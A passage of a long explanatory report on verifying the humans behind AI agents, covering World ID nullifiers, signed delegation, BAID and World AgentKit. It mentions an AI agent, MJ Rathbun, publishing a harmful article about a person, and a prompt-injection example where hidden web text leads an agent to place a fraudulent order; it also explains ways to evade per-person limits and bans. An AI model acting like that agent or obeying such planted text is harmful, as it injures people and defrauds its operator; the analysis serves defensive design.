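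Account recovery could make bans last longer. According to World's code documentation, a nullifier now depends on the user, the service and the action, such as opening an account. If Maria loses her phone and adds a new key to the same World ID account, she should get the same nullifier and remain banned. But the ban lapses if the service renames the action, because that changes the nullifier.

Each nullifier is single-use, so a service accepts it once per action and rejects repeats. Returning visitors can use a "session" proof instead. World's documentation warns that the number in a session proof does not guarantee uniqueness, so a service that counted those numbers could count one person many times.

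If a nullifier depended only on public information, anyone could guess it by trying every account in the public registry. World therefore has a group of servers add a secret to the calculation. They use an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), which lets them apply a secret key to a number without seeing the number or the result.

For example, using arithmetic modulo 23, suppose the hash of Maria's account, the service and the action is 4. The servers' joint key is 5, the sum of the 2 held by one server and the 3 held by the other.

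1. Maria's phone picks the random number 3 and sends 4³ = 64, which reduces to 18.
2. The first server returns 18² = 324, which reduces to 2. The second returns 18³ = 5,832, which reduces to 13.
3. The phone multiplies the answers to get 26, which reduces to 3.
4. To undo its random number, the phone calculates 3⁴ = 81, which reduces to 12.

The result equals 4⁵ modulo 23, but neither server has had access to the 4 or the 12. Raising to the fourth power undoes the disguise because 3 × 4 = 12, and 4¹² modulo 23 is 4 again. If Maria repeats the action with a different random number, the servers receive different values but she still gets 12. Real systems use enormous numbers and typically split the key so that some servers can be offline.

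### If the servers colluded

A single server holding the whole key could calculate every possible user's nullifier and look for a match. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* warns about this risk in a similar design for Google and other web accounts. If the key is split, several operators have to collude to do this. The table shows what different groups could learn, assuming that a nullifier depends only on the account, service, action and joint key.

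| Who shares information | What they could learn |
|---|---|
| Two services | Nothing from the nullifiers, though email addresses or browser data might identify shared users |
| Most of the computers that compare irises | The stored iris codes, and whether someone whose eyes they can scan has enrolled |
| Enough nullifier servers and one service | Which registry account is behind each nullifier on that service |
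| Enough nullifier servers and several services | Everything an account has done on those services |
| Both groups of servers, the services and whoever handled enrolment | Which person used which services, if someone recorded which scan led to which account |

None of these groups would automatically learn a name, but a registry account might be traceable through a payment, a recovery agent or an internet address. World's software can send requests through a relay that hides the user's address from the server, but this protection fails if the operators of the relay and the server compare their records.

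Courts might obtain the same information without secret collusion, by ordering enough operators to cooperate. That could let someone in Shambaugh's position use a system built for exclusion for tracing as well. A government looking for a critic could do the same. Having operators in several countries makes this harder, because one court may not have authority over enough of them.

*Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system comparable to World's, in which servers jointly compute a nullifier from an official identifier. The system protects users' privacy from outsiders and from groups of servers too small to use the key. However, an issuer can match its own users to their nullifiers without colluding with anyone, by submitting their identifiers to the servers. Ethereum IPTF therefore recommends restricting requests to the servers. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* also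 notes that uniqueness depends on a stable key. If World's servers changed their joint key, every nullifier would change too, and services would lose track of the people they had banned.

*Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, a post on a cryptography blog, notes that Worldcoin made it optional to provide personal information, but people could still volunteer it, and a record that included a name would make the cryptography much less useful. The post also warns that the system becomes risky if iris scans can be used to steal money. Any recovery method that relied on an iris scan would need to prevent such theft.

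### Selfies and passports

World ID verification no longer always involves the Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* lists three levels of verification: a selfie, a government identity document and an iris scan. Each service chooses which level to require. UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?* describes the selfie check as an easier option for less sensitive uses.

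A selfie can provide evidence that a live person is present, but faces are far less distinctive than irises. At a false-match rate of one in 1,000, a good benchmark for face recognition in mixed conditions, a newcomer would falsely match about 18,000 of 18 million people. The system would have to reject almost every newcomer or give up on ensuring that each person enrols only once worldwide.

Documents are better at telling people apart, but World has argued that they cannot establish uniqueness worldwide. WorldDAO's copy of the white paper says matching different documents to one person is highly error-prone because addresses change and new documents have new numbers.

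A site that accepts all three levels might count one person three times unless World compares the enrolments, just as a site that accepts several issuers might. A service that wants one account per person should therefore accept only the Orb, though the errors described above would remain. Readers can also learn little about a particular site from the headline figure of 18 million users if that site admits people with a selfie.

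### Accounts for sale

People have sold World accounts since at least 2023. In May of that year, the Chinese news outlet BlockBeats reported that resellers in China were offering accounts verified by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for $30 or less. World said it knew of a few hundred cases in which people had signed up for an account that went to someone else. World could count only the cases it had detected, and neither its figure nor the BlockBeats report shows how large the market was.

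In August 2024, Singapore police warned the public not to sell World accounts or give them away. In September, the government told parliament that police were investigating seven people suspected of trading in accounts and tokens without a licence. These reports concern sales more than rentals, so there is little evidence of how often people lend their accounts.

Early buyers probably wanted the WLD that came with an account. That motive has weakened because the token's price has fallen about 95% from its peak (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). But as more services accept World ID, accounts become useful for getting around limits on purchases, free trials or AI agents.

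World has two main countermeasures to account sales. Face Auth, first piloted in September 2024, compares a live selfie with the Orb image stored on the user's phone. The second, account recovery, could let a seller take back a sold account, as on Idena and BrightID, so a buyer cannot be sure of keeping it.

Recovery does little to discourage renting, because a renter expects to return the account. Version 4.0 might make renting safer for the owner, who could in principle let a renter use one key and cancel it later without giving up control of the account. World introduced multiple keys for people with several devices, and there is no public evidence that renters use them this way. However, a service cannot tell from an anonymous proof who controls a key.

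Whether renting is profitable depends on how much a service lets each account do:

renting pays when *u* × *v* > *r*

Here *u* is the number of uses the account allows during the rental, *v* is the profit from each use, and *r* is the rent. Suppose an account costs $30 a month to rent. If a ticket seller allows each person two tickets a month and a reseller makes $20 on each, the reseller makes $40 and keeps $10 after rent. With a limit of one ticket, the reseller would lose $10.

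Low limits on one service may not be enough, because a renter can use the same account elsewhere. Suppose the ticket seller allows one ticket, worth $20, and three other sites each allow one fake review, worth $5. The account now brings in $35, so renting is profitable again. Each site records only one permitted use, and the nullifiers prevent the sites from being able to tell that they have the same visitor.

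AI agents can make small profits worthwhile because they are cheap to run and can work continuously. If a service allows 10,000 automated actions a month and each is worth half a cent, an account rented for $30 a month brings in $50. A limit of 5,000 would reduce this to $25, less than the rent. Banning the account halfway through the month would also halve the number of actions. But if one harmful act is worth more than the rent, as a defamatory article might be to someone with a grudge, no limit above zero makes renting unprofitable.

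### Regulators and courts

Paying people to enrol helped World grow, but several authorities decided that the payments undermined consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the companies behind Worldcoin to erase the biometric data they had collected there. Torpey reports that the court found they had obtained consent by offering WLD tokens. In October 2025, the Philippines' National Privacy Commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop, saying the tokens exerted "undue influence" and made consent invalid.

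Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, had reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. It prohibited Tools for Humanity from paying people for iris scans because the payments could sway people in need and because users could not have their data deleted. The company said it was complying with Brazilian law and challenged the decision. In March 2025, the ANPD upheld the ban and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of non-compliance.

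Other objections concerned how much data World collected and what control people had over it. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning in May 2024 after finding that its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". Spain's data protection agency had imposed a temporary ban in March, citing complaints that the project gave people inadequate information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw consent. Tools for Humanity accused the Spanish agency of bypassing EU rules, but a court refused to suspend the ban. In June 2024, the company agreed to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or until Bavaria's data protection authority, which leads EU supervision of the company, made its decision.

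In December 2024, the Bavarian authority ordered World to provide a deletion procedure that complied with EU law, to obtain explicit consent for some kinds of processing and to delete some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed and asked the courts to clarify whether its technology makes the data anonymous. EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so if the split iris codes are anonymous, people have no legal right to have them deleted. The argument against anonymity is that the system exists to recognise a person who returns, even if no single computer can do so.

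Without payments, World needs another reason for people to visit an Orb. Axios cites figures of about 17.9 million sign-ups, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. World is now offering to put Orbs in the offices of companies that use World ID to verify employees on Zoom calls. This avoids buying consent with tokens, but employees may not feel free to refuse a scan that their employer wants.

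A right to deletion also conflicts with permanent bans. Even if World closed Maria's account when it deleted her iris code, she could enrol again, and her new account would have new nullifiers. A banned operator could therefore evade the ban by asking for deletion and enrolling again at an Orb.

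## Signed delegation: linking an agent's key and code to its operator

World ID can establish that someone is a unique person, but it does not by itself connect that person to a particular AI agent. To make that connection, the operator has to sign a grant that identifies the agent, and websites need a way to check the grant.

### Three tokens

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding agents to the systems people already use to log in. When someone signs in to a website with Google, Google acts as an identity provider and vouches for the user through a standard called OpenID Connect. A related standard, OAuth 2.0, lets people give one service limited access to their account on another, as when a calendar app reads bookings from an airline.

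Under the proposal, an agent presents three tokens, or signed records:

- The user's ID token comes from the identity provider and identifies Maria, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limits. A hospital website could learn from it that a doctor's agent cannot process video.
- The delegation token, which Maria signs herself, authorises the agent to act for her. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with an expiry date and any limits on what the agent may do.

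Maria logs in to the provider, registers the agent and signs the delegation token. When the agent orders a book, the shop checks the signatures, the references, the expiry date and whether the order is within the limits. The token can also include an address where the shop can check whether Maria has withdrawn it. If a thief attached her delegation token to a different agent's ID token, the hashes would not match.

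Limits work best when ordinary software can enforce them. Maria might tell her agent to buy books for her course "but nothing expensive", which two shops could interpret differently. South and colleagues suggest that a language model turn such instructions into precise rules, such as a list of shops and a spending limit, for Maria to approve. She might miss a mistake in the rules, especially if the agent asks for approval so often that she stops reading. But a shop that enforces a €50 limit will refuse a €60 order even if someone has tricked the agent into placing it.

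The connection to a human is only as strong as the account behind the ID token. South and colleagues would accept an easily replaced email account, but suggest services could also ask for a personhood credential.

### Stolen keys and substituted code

A signature from an agent's key shows only that someone had access to the key. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, point out that a thief could run a malicious program and sign its output with the stolen key, and every signature check would pass. Their system, BAID, also checks who started the agent and which program it is running.

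BAID gives each agent an identifier that combines its name, its user's ID, a hash of its settings and a commitment that acts as a fingerprint of its code. The user registers the agent on a blockchain. The agent then runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that a particular program produced a particular output without revealing private inputs. Changing one line of the code changes the commitment, so an impostor running different code could not produce a proof that matches the registered agent.

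The proofs come in three stages:

1. A camera photographs the operator, and software reduces the face to 128 numbers. The first proof shows that they are close enough to the numbers stored in the agent's settings.
2. The second proof shows that the settings match the hash on the blockchain.
3. Each time the agent takes a turn, a further proof shows that it followed its code and which server sent any outside information it used. Each proof also verifies the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder a step, such as a payment approval.

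Suppose the face check described each face with two numbers instead of 128. If the stored face is (0.6, 0.8) and the new photograph gives (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.6×0.8 + 0.8×0.6 = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. With a threshold of 0.9, the operator passes.

However, the software calculates these numbers before the proof begins, so the proof does not show that they came from a camera. A thief who copied the entire agent and could read its settings might submit the stored numbers as if they were new, which would give a similarity of 0.6×0.6 + 0.8×0.8 = 1. The thief would also have the right code and settings, so BAID seems to protect much better against someone who has only the key than against someone with a full copy.

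Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory. The face proof took 15 seconds, the settings proof took 31, and the proof for each of three turns took between 38 and 40. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 turns would need about 11 hours to prove them. Checking a proof took 14 to 93 milliseconds. The proofs grew by about 250 KB per turn, from 737 KB after the first to 1,236 KB after the third, although Lin and colleagues describe their size as constant in the paper's appendix. BAID therefore suits occasional high-value transactions better than everyday browsing.

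Most agents also depend on a model that runs on another company's servers. BAID can prove that a reply came from OpenAI's server, but not which model wrote it or whether it was any good. MJ Rathbun's operator could have registered a program that switched between several providers, and the proofs would still have been valid.

A face check at the start also doesn't show that the operator approved what the agent did hours later, as when MJ Rathbun published its article. BAID can repeat the check before sensitive actions, but the agent then has to wait for its operator and can't take those actions autonomously.

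Secure hardware can also attest to code. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement identifying it, which is much faster than proving every step. But Otsuka and colleagues note that operators can run the same program in many such areas, and that the hardware will still run a hijacked agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* criticises designs that rely on an outside issuer to certify an agent's model, because a compromised issuer could approve a substitute without anyone checking what is running.

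*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) goes further and derives a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from the agent's private key. A blockchain then rejects any action by a network with different weights. The test agent ran for 2.36 days, but it had only 416 weights, and they were effectively random, whereas a useful language model needs trained weights. Two agents with the same key also behaved identically, so someone who stole the key could still make a perfect copy of the agent.

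### One order through a sub-agent

Suppose Maria's agent has her €50 grant for books and hires a sub-agent that specialises in second-hand shops. The sub-agent finds a book for €18.

| Signed by | What the signature covers |
|---|---|
| Maria | Her agent may spend €50 on books until Friday |
| Her agent | The sub-agent may spend €20 on one book until Wednesday |
| The sub-agent | An order for an €18 book, placed on Tuesday |

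The shop checks all three signatures and confirms that each step stays within the limits of the previous one. China's national identity layer has its own rules for what a sub-agent inherits.

To protect Maria's budget, someone has to keep a running total as well as check each link. If her agent hired five sub-agents and gave each €20, every grant would be below Maria's limit, but together they could spend €100. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that sets aside part of the total before it approves each transaction. It checks an organisation's own records for what an agent may do, so it assumes the organisation is known.

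Cancelling a grant is harder than making one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (edited by South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, compares two ways for an agent to pass authority to a sub-agent. In the first, the agent asks a central server for a narrower token. This takes longer, but the server has a record of the sub-agent and can stop issuing tokens when Maria cancels. In the second, the agent adds restrictions to its own token without contacting anyone. If Maria cancels on Monday, a shop that has not been notified may still accept the sub-agent's order on Tuesday.

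South describes this problem as largely unsolved. He suggests limiting how many operations a token allows, since an expiry date alone gives little protection against an agent that can do a great deal in a few minutes.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that a sub-agent may continue working after the agent that gave it the task has changed its plan. The paper describes a system, VERA, that tracks every grant and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent grant remains valid. Under VERA, Maria's cancellation would end the sub-agent's work for her but not its work for other people.

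These designs are ahead of what people can use today. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove which human had authorised an action three or four steps down a delegation chain.

### Where responsibility becomes unclear

When a company's agents share a key, it can be unclear which agent placed an order and which employee set that agent up. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents identities of their own. A customer can still hold the company responsible, so sharing a key mainly makes it harder for the company to correct the fault or discipline someone. If two companies share a key, outsiders may not know which one to approach.

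Sub-agents created during a task are harder to trace because they may exist for only a few seconds and never appear in a register. If Maria's agent hires one from another company, there are two operators. If the sub-agent then buys the wrong book, Maria may have given vague instructions, her agent may have passed them on badly, or the other company's software may be faulty. A complete chain of signatures would show what each party authorised, but not how to divide the blame. The two companies' logs may also be incompatible, and only 24.4% of organisations in the same survey had full visibility into communication between their agents.

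An attacker can also take control without stealing a key. For example, a bookseller could hide text on a web page that instructs visiting agents to buy a worthless book for €45. Maria's agent might obey, and the shop would find a valid signature and an order within her limit. The limit stops her from losing more than €50, but the order would still be recorded as authorised by her. BAID's proof of which server supplied the information could help her show where the instruction came from.

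Under the doctrine of apparent authority in agency law, a principal can be liable for an act that an outsider reasonably believed the principal had authorised. South and colleagues argue that signed delegation would replace some of the guesswork about authority with evidence. They cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, although the airline had denied responsibility. They also acknowledge that courts may struggle to apply these doctrines to software that learns or acts independently. A signed grant would make it easier for an honest shop to hold Maria to an order, but it would not settle whether she should pay a shop that had tricked her agent.

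### The case for naming operators

Most standards work begins with workplaces and payments, where an institution already knows who the user is. An employer can attach an agent to an employee's account, and a bank has checked its customers' identities. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which users sign "mandates" for their agents' purchases, also begins with users who are already known.

South's OpenID Foundation paper recommends tokens that identify the user and the agent separately. At present, an agent that logs in with Maria's password leaves much the same record as if she had acted herself. The paper also criticises the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect AI models to tools, for letting any program register without a link to an accountable person or company. It advises against anonymous access wherever security matters.

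Otsuka and colleagues found the same assumption in a draft submitted to the IETF that links each agent to a human or organisational owner. The draft was far from finished in April 2026, and its security section still read "TODO Security".

Web Bot Auth, another IETF proposal, is a partial exception. It lets a website verify which platform runs an agent without identifying the platform's customer. If the platform is a large company, it could suspend the customer after a complaint. This would not have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun's operator ran the software independently.

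A name gives victims someone to sue. It also lets a website warn an operator whose agent is out of control, and lets several websites recognise the same offender. People may be more reluctant to be named as the operators of strangers' agents if a court can find them.

Most of these benefits do not require every website to know Maria's name. An identity provider could forward a warning to her or reveal her name under a court order. OpenID Connect already lets the provider give each website a different identifier for the same user, so the shop need not learn who she is.

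### The privacy objection

A provider that holds people's names gets a detailed view of their lives. South and colleagues warn that providers could track agents across services. An agent that books medical appointments, applies for jobs and reads political news for Maria could reveal more about her than her own occasional logins. Using a different identifier for each website prevents the websites from matching their records, but the provider can still see which websites she uses.

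BAID has almost the opposite problem. Its users can register without publishing their names, because an approved institution checks their identity and they prove in zero knowledge that they passed. But the blockchain lists all of a user's agents under one permanent ID, so anyone who connects one of those agents to Maria can identify the rest as hers. The identity check also makes extra IDs harder to obtain but doesn't limit each person to one.

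Hiding the contents of a credential may not be enough to protect privacy either. Each check leaves a record of when it happened and which service requested it, and together these records can reveal what an organisation's agents are doing. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of company systems that found 144 machine identities for every human one, so there may be many such records. Investigators want to link these events, but linking them undermines privacy. The review found no framework that supported both investigation and privacy.

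Strict identity rules can also exclude legitimate users. Large companies have staff to manage agents' credentials, but hobbyists and small organisations often do not. Otsuka and colleagues expect some of these smaller operators to move their agents to unofficial channels, where nobody keeps records. South warns of a "two-tiered web" that restricts anonymous agents while identified ones move freely.

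### Replacing the name with an anonymous credential

The three-token protocol could work without Maria's name if her personhood credential replaced her ID token. Her phone would prove in zero knowledge that she held a valid credential, that 7302 was her nullifier for the bookshop, and that she had approved this grant for this agent. The proof would cover the exact wording of the grant, so a thief could not attach it to another agent. The shop would check the agent's signature, limits and expiry date as before, and no identity provider would learn of the visit.

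Two shops could still link her activity, despite the different nullifiers, if the agent used the same public key or agent-ID token at both. The agent would need a new key for each shop and could not use BAID's public identifier. Instead, it might prove that its code was on an approved list without revealing which entry was its own. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose a related proof that a specific agent's request complies with a policy, while some of the information behind the decision stays private.

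Maria's phone also cannot prepare a proof for a shop her agent has not found yet. The agent could contact the phone for each new shop, but then it could not work while the phone was off. Giving the agent her secret would be dangerous, because anyone who hijacked the agent could use her credential everywhere.

*PCC* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a credential that its holder can pass on in restricted form. Each delegation updates a single proof, which shows that every step began from a valid credential and only narrowed the permissions. The final agent can prove its authority without revealing who delegated it or how many steps there were. In tests with up to 16 delegations, the proof stayed at 7.3 KB and took about 36 milliseconds to check. A version meant to withstand quantum computers needed 158 KB and about one second for each delegation. The design assumes that the original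 issuer is honest.

The shop would still need a nullifier to ban anyone, so each delegation would have to keep a link to Maria's secret without giving the agent the secret. World's AgentKit takes a simpler approach and keeps a registry that connects agents' wallets to verified people.

The table compares a named login with an anonymous credential that has a lasting nullifier for each service.

| What a service or victim may need | Named login | Anonymous credential |
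|---|---|---|
| Proof that the operator authorised the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Enforceable limits and an expiry date | Yes | Yes |
| A ban that a new account cannot evade | Only if the provider allows one account per person | Yes, if the issuer allows one credential per person |
| Recognising the same operator on another service | Yes, if both services receive the same identifier | No |
| Proof that the operator may act for a company | Yes, if the company confirms it | Only if the credential includes that authority |
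| Someone to sue | Yes, if the provider knows the real name | No |

The anonymous version can make bans harder to evade than a login based on an email address. But a victim has nobody to sue unless a trusted party can reveal the operator's name, as the opener can in a group signature scheme.

The anonymous version works poorly for companies. If an employee used a personal credential to authorise the company's agent, a ban would still apply to the employee after they changed jobs, while the company could ask a colleague to authorise a replacement agent.

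Sub-agents from other companies create a similar problem. If a hidden chain produces only Maria's nullifier, the shop will ban her even when the other company's software caused the harm. The shop could ask for a nullifier from every operator in the chain, but that would reveal the number of operators, which is part of what Wang and colleagues set out to hide.

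## World AgentKit: one human behind many agents

A signed grant can show who authorised an agent, but not how many other agents that person runs. This question came up in early 2026 on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans are only supposed to watch. Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that World cited Moltbook as an example of the problem when it launched AgentKit that March. AgentKit lets someone with a World ID register AI agents so that services can recognise which ones have the same person behind them.

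### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents. On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz told the site that a configuration error had left its database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

Each agent's record held an API key, a token for claiming ownership of the agent, and a code from its registration. Nothing limited how many agents someone could register, so a short program could have created millions. The site also did not check whether an agent was AI, so a person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) noted that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI.

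Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ownership figures support the claim that people had fleets, but they don't show how many posts people wrote themselves. Some owners may also have had far more agents than the average. If one person had registered a million agents, the other owners would have averaged about 29 each. The figure of 17,000 isn't a reliable count of people either, because someone with two email addresses might have had two owner accounts.

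The database also exposed every agent's API key, which would have let an attacker post as any of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes how weak verification and poor key handling made identities on the site ambiguous. While the database was open, a post under an agent's name was weak evidence that the agent or its owner had written it.

### How a service recognises the human

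AgentKit identifies an agent by its wallet, a key pair that people normally use to hold cryptocurrency. Each wallet has a public address. Suppose Maria wants her agent to use Exa, a search service for AI agents. Exa's *World AgentKit* and Niels (2026), in *World AgentKit Explained*, describe the following steps:

1. Maria, who has already had her irises scanned, enters her agent's wallet address in AgentKit's registration program and approves the registration in World's phone app.
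2. A relay server sends the registration to AgentBook, a public registry on World's blockchain. AgentBook connects the wallet address to an anonymous identifier for Maria, such as 6120.
3. The agent sends Exa a search. Exa replies with a request for payment and a challenge, a short message that names Exa's website and includes a random number.
4. The agent signs the challenge with the wallet's private key and sends the search again.
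5. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook, finds 6120 and checks whether Maria has any free searches left. If she has none, the agent has to pay.

The payment request uses x402, a system from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets websites charge software small amounts automatically. The random number stops anyone from reusing a signed challenge. Naming the website stops one service from using the agent's signature at another.

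Niels writes that the agent presents a zero-knowledge proof with its request, but in Exa's integration the agent sends only an ordinary signature. Maria proves once, when she registers the wallet, that she is a unique human. After that, services rely on AgentBook.

If Moltbook had used AgentKit, it could have stored the wallets' public addresses and left the private keys with the agents, instead of storing keys that let anyone who had them post as an agent. An attacker who could edit the database could still have changed posts. AgentKit would also have let Moltbook count the people behind its agents, but it would not have kept out humans pretending to be AI, because a person can also sign with a registered wallet.

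Tiago Sada, the chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, compares AgentKit to giving an agent "power of attorney". But a power of attorney usually states what the representative may do, and the signed challenge doesn't include limits such as Maria's €50 for books. It shows only that someone used the wallet's key. Browserbase rents out web browsers for agents, and its *Human verification with AgentKit* states that any agent with that key can prove human backing. If someone stole the key, services would count the thief's agent as Maria's. The instructions from Exa and Browserbase explain how to register a wallet but not how to remove one.

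### Three free uses for 100 agents

AgentLair, an email service for agents, gives each verified person three free emails through AgentKit, as Pico (2026), in *Human-Verified Agent Email*, explains. The number of free uses an operator can get is

free uses = limit per human × number of World IDs

The number of agents does not matter, but the number of credentials does.

| Operator | Agents | World IDs | Free emails |
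|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One person with one agent | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One person with many agents | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Someone renting other people's credentials | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Renting credentials to get more free emails would make no sense, because AgentLair charges one cent for an extra email, so the 300 free emails would be worth only $3 in total. Renting becomes more worthwhile when the limits are higher or the goods are more valuable. Exa gives each person 100 free searches and 100 free page retrievals a month, so 100 rented credentials would provide 20,000 free requests a month. Niels suggests that AgentKit would let a ticket seller enforce a limit of two tickets per person, but an operator with 100 rented credentials could still buy 200 tickets.

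Pico's published code may also let someone exceed the limit without renting anything. The program reads how many free emails a person has used, sends the next one, and then records it. If 100 of Maria's agents each sent an email at the same moment, the program might read a count of zero for every request, and all 100 emails could be free. A service can prevent this by reserving each use before it sends the email.

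The limits described so far apply only to free use. After an operator's three free emails are used up, AgentLair lets the agent pay to send more, so someone could send another 10,000 for about $100. An operator without a World ID could do the same. The price may deter some spam, but it does not limit how many emails one person can send.

A service also has to look up the wallet in AgentBook, because a valid signature does not show that wallets belong to different people. ETHGlobal describes a prize-winning AgentKit prototype whose demonstration wallets were not registered. The software checked their signatures but treated each wallet as a separate human, so anyone with 100 wallets could have taken 100 places.

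Another option is to limit how many agents each person can have. Celo's *Self Agent ID* describes a registry in which people verify themselves with a passport or identity card and may register one agent each by default. That makes agents easy to count, but Maria could not have one agent for work and another for shopping unless the registry raised its limit. Her single agent could also send as many emails as 100 agents, so a service trying to limit volume would still need to count uses.

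### The same identifier at every service

AgentKit appears to give every service the same identifier for Maria. Pico's code looks up the identifier in AgentBook using the wallet's address and the name of the blockchain, but not the name of the service, so two services that look up the same wallet should get the same identifier. Exa also explains that two agents backed by the same World ID share one allowance, which means their wallets must lead to one identifier.

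That would fit the description of World ID nullifiers in Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking*. If registering an agent counts as one action, all of Maria's registrations would produce the same number. This is an inference from how services use AgentKit, and AgentBook might assign different identifiers on different blockchains. But the registry probably couldn't give each service a different number, because the service's name is not part of the lookup.

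Suppose Maria uses a separate wallet for each of three agents:

| Wallet | What the agent does | Identifier in AgentBook |
|---|---|---:|
| A | Orders books | 6120 |
| B | Books medical appointments | 6120 |
| C | Posts on a political forum | 6120 |

The bookshop deals only with wallet A, but it can search the public registry for 6120 and find wallets B and C. Someone who has never dealt with Maria could make the same search. AgentBook does not show what the agents using B and C do, but the bookshop could learn that from the clinic or the forum, or from payments on a public blockchain.

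Using a new wallet for each service therefore does not protect her, because AgentBook links them all. World ID 4.0 avoids this problem when people verify themselves, but AgentKit's registry reintroduces it.

With the registry, Maria's phone does not need to be on when her agent finds a new shop, because the agent can sign the challenge itself and the shop can check AgentBook. However, this arrangement gives Maria less privacy.

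World's instructions for agents may increase that privacy risk. According to *agentkit-x402*, skills.sh's copy of those instructions, an agent that receives a payment request should try AgentKit before paying. An agent that follows them could reveal its operator's identifier to avoid a one-cent payment. Maria could prevent this by having the agent pay from an unregistered wallet, but the service would then have no evidence that a unique person was behind the agent.

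Browserbase offers some protection by standing between the agent and the websites it visits. It checks AgentBook and then provides a browser that several bot-detection companies recognise. The websites see neither Maria's wallet nor her World ID, so they cannot use AgentBook to connect her visits. But they also cannot count her agents or ban her, so they have to rely on Browserbase for both.

In *zkagent*, hamr0 proposes that a person scan a passport once and receive a different anonymous tag for each website. All of that person's agents would use the same tag on a given site, so the site could ban them together but could not recognise them elsewhere. The project has not yet produced working software.

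*World and Coinbase Launch AgentKit to Verify Humans Behind AI Agents* (Morano, 2026) reported that World planned to release AgentKit 1.0 alongside World ID 4.0. It is unclear whether AgentKit 1.0 was meant to change the identifier. The integrations by Exa and Browserbase both use AgentBook to look up a wallet.

### Blocking an operator

The shared identifier makes bans stronger. If a service blocks 6120 instead of a single wallet, the ban covers all of Maria's registered agents and any she later registers under the same identifier. Services could also exchange lists of blocked identifiers, a practice that ordinary World ID nullifiers prevent.

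This would make lending a credential riskier, because a ban could spread to services that the lender uses. Mistaken bans would spread too. If an attacker took over Maria's book-buying agent and several services blocked 6120, her medical agent could also lose access. She would need a way to appeal, and proving that she was the person behind 6120 might mean giving up some of her anonymity.

A ban also works only if the service requires AgentKit, and Exa and Browserbase do not. If AgentKit verification fails at Exa, the agent can pay instead. If the proof is missing or invalid at Browserbase, a paying customer gets a standard browser rather than an error. An operator whose identifier these companies had banned could therefore continue without AgentKit and lose only its benefits, unless the companies also blocked the operator's payment wallet.

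Browserbase checks the proof only when a session begins, so even a successful ban might not take effect until the next session. Customers with an account can get the same recognised browsers through their subscription, without AgentKit. Browserbase has to enforce its rules on these customers through their accounts.

These companies use AgentKit mainly to reward verified operators. Another copy of World's instructions, hosted on SkillsMP, lists three modes: free access, a free trial and a discount. Niels explains that developers can also require proof that a human is behind an agent, with or without payment. Requiring proof would suit a service that wants to exclude abusers, but it would also exclude everyone without a World ID.

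With a compulsory check, GitHub could have blocked MJ Rathbun's operator and all agents registered under the same identifier, but it could not have told Shambaugh the operator's name. Pico also points out that AgentKit shows that a human authorised an agent, not how the agent will behave. Even if the operator had registered MJ Rathbun honestly, the agent's article would have been just as harmful.

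The same problem affects people who receive email from an agent. AgentLair can connect the sender to identifier 6120, but the recipient cannot tell from that number whom to sue. The recipient can ask AgentLair to block the identifier, and AgentLair then has to decide whether the complaint is justified. AgentKit provides no rules for that decision and no fund to compensate victims.

### Whether anyone could trace the operator

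AgentBook does not contain names, but other records might identify an operator. The relay that submits registrations handles each wallet's address, and such a server can usually see the time and the sender's IP address. Whoever runs the relay could keep those records, although there is no evidence that they do. A court could then ask the internet provider who was using the IP address. An operator who registered through a VPN would be harder to find.

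World's nullifier servers are another possible source. If AgentBook's identifiers are nullifiers of the kind that World ID 4.0 uses, enough colluding server operators could match them to World ID accounts, though not directly to names. The operators would not need a service to share its records, because AgentBook is public.

Payments are probably the easiest way to identify Maria. Many people buy cryptocurrency from an exchange that has checked their identity, and Browserbase suggests using one wallet for both payments and AgentKit for convenience. If Maria funded wallet A from such an exchange, an investigator could trace the payment and ask a court to order the exchange to disclose her name. AgentBook would then connect her to wallets B and C, even if she had never used them for payments.

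A careful operator could keep the registered wallets separate from any payments, which Browserbase also allows. Someone using a rented credential would be even harder to identify, because tracing the identifier would lead to the person whose eyes the Orb scanned. AgentKit may therefore expose ordinary users who take no precautions while failing to identify someone who planned to cause harm.

### Announcements and actual use

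Pico connected AgentKit to AgentLair with about 150 lines of code and published the result on launch day. Exa and Browserbase have also added AgentKit to working products. These integrations show that AgentKit works, but none of the three companies has published how many people or agents use it.

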